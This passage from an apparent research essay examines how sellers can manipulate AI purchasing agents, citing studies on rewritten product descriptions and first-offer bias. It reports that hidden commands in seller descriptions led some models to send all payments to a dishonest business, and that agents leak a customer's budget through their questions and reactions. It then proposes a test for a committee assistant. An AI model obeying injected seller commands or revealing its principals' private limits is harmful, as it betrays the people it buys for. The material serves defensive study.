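Sellers can take advantage of this. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, to appeal to the buying agent. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised the share by 23.6 points. A seller competing for a large contract could afford to try many versions.

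A seller's speed can matter even more than its wording. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. The benefit to customers also fell when agents saw 100 search results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

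The same study tested dishonest descriptions, such as fake awards, scare stories about competitors and hidden commands to the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Hidden commands often got GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

These models are now old, and the shopping tasks were much simpler than a software purchase. Still, a few easy precautions would deal with most of the problems. The purchasing officer can set a deadline and give the assistant all the bids together, so that no seller gains by answering first. The assistant can compare a table of checked facts rather than the sellers' own descriptions. It can also repeat the comparison with the bids in a different order and tell the heads if its assessment changes.

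#### What a seller learns from how an agent shops

An agent may reveal how much its customer would pay just by shopping the way that customer would. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an AI agent shop for headphones from an AI seller. In one version, the agent knew a budget it was told not to disclose. In the other, it had no budget, only a description of its customer, such as a student with little money or a serious audiophile. The researchers had assigned each description a maximum price between $50 and $500. A third model then read the conversation and estimated the customer's maximum.

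The estimate rose by only $21 for every $100 increase in the true figure when the agent had the secret budget, but by $100 when it had the description. The seller's side could therefore learn more from an agent that knew no number than from one that was hiding a number. Removing every mention of the customer's job, possessions and circumstances from the conversation lowered the $100 increase only to $93, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices were enough to reveal the budget. The student's agent, for example, expressed concern about a $40 difference.

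Alavi and Nozari call this effect role coherence. They used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for every role, which may have made the buyer easier to read. They also based the maximum prices on their own idea of each customer rather than on real people's spending. The effect could well be larger or smaller in a real purchase.

A description of a buying committee would reveal more than a price. If the agent knows that Support is desperate for a new system and Finance is reluctant, it may sound eager when it asks about features and nervous when it asks about cost. A seller could then guess where the committee is divided. Alavi and Nozari suggest putting an intermediary between the description and the seller, though they haven't tested this. The company could do so by keeping the heads' scores and reasons in a separate system and giving the agent that talks to sellers only a neutral list of requirements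 and questions.

### A test with three heads and a seller

PrincipalBench has one principal and an opponent, while Muses-Bench has several users but no seller. Some newer tests also leave out part of the problem. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a neutral model has to work out and apply both sides' interests, whereas the committee's assistant owes the seller no loyalty. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents that bargain for firms in supply chains with the best play that economic theory predicts. Those agents have fixed objectives, but the three heads are still arguing about theirs. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) concerns personal agents that bargain for their owners.

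Some failures happen only when a divided group is dealing with a seller. Suppose the seller of A tells Support, "I could improve the offer if I knew what was bothering Finance." Support asks the assistant, which answers because Support is a member of the committee. Support then passes the answer on. The seller now knows who the holdout is and why, even though the assistant has never spoken to the seller.

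Researchers could test for this with the reply-drafting module. At first, language models would play the three heads, each with its own concerns and private facts. The module would be good in 30% of the purchases. The seller would know which ones, earn a reward for every sale, and be able to write to each head and to the assistant. The same seller and committee would go through 20 purchases in a row to give the seller time to adapt.

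The researchers would compare four arrangements: no assistant, a shared log without AI, an assistant that answers each head separately, and one that also pools sellers' messages. They would test each arrangement under a majority rule and under a unanimity rule. In some purchases, the seller should be honest and tell the heads different things only because they asked different questions.

| What to measure | A sign of failure |
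|---|---|
| Bad modules approved | More than with the shared log alone |
| Good modules rejected | More than with no assistant |
| Information reaching the seller | The seller can identify the holdout or estimate the budget ceiling |
| Wrongful refusals | Finance can't get its own figures from the assistant |
| False alarms | The assistant accuses an honest seller of contradicting itself |
| Equal treatment | The assistant warns Support about a contradiction but doesn't warn Finance |

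The researchers could measure what information reaches the seller by varying one secret at a time, as in the test for the budget ceiling. They should also count what the seller learns through the heads, since checking only the assistant's messages would miss the question that Support passed along.

An 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 75% to 60% would require about 150 independent purchases in each arrangement. Purchases by the same committee aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. Running that many purchases would be affordable with models playing the department heads but expensive with people. People would still have to take part eventually, because a busy head of support may read none of the messages in the log, while a model may read them all.
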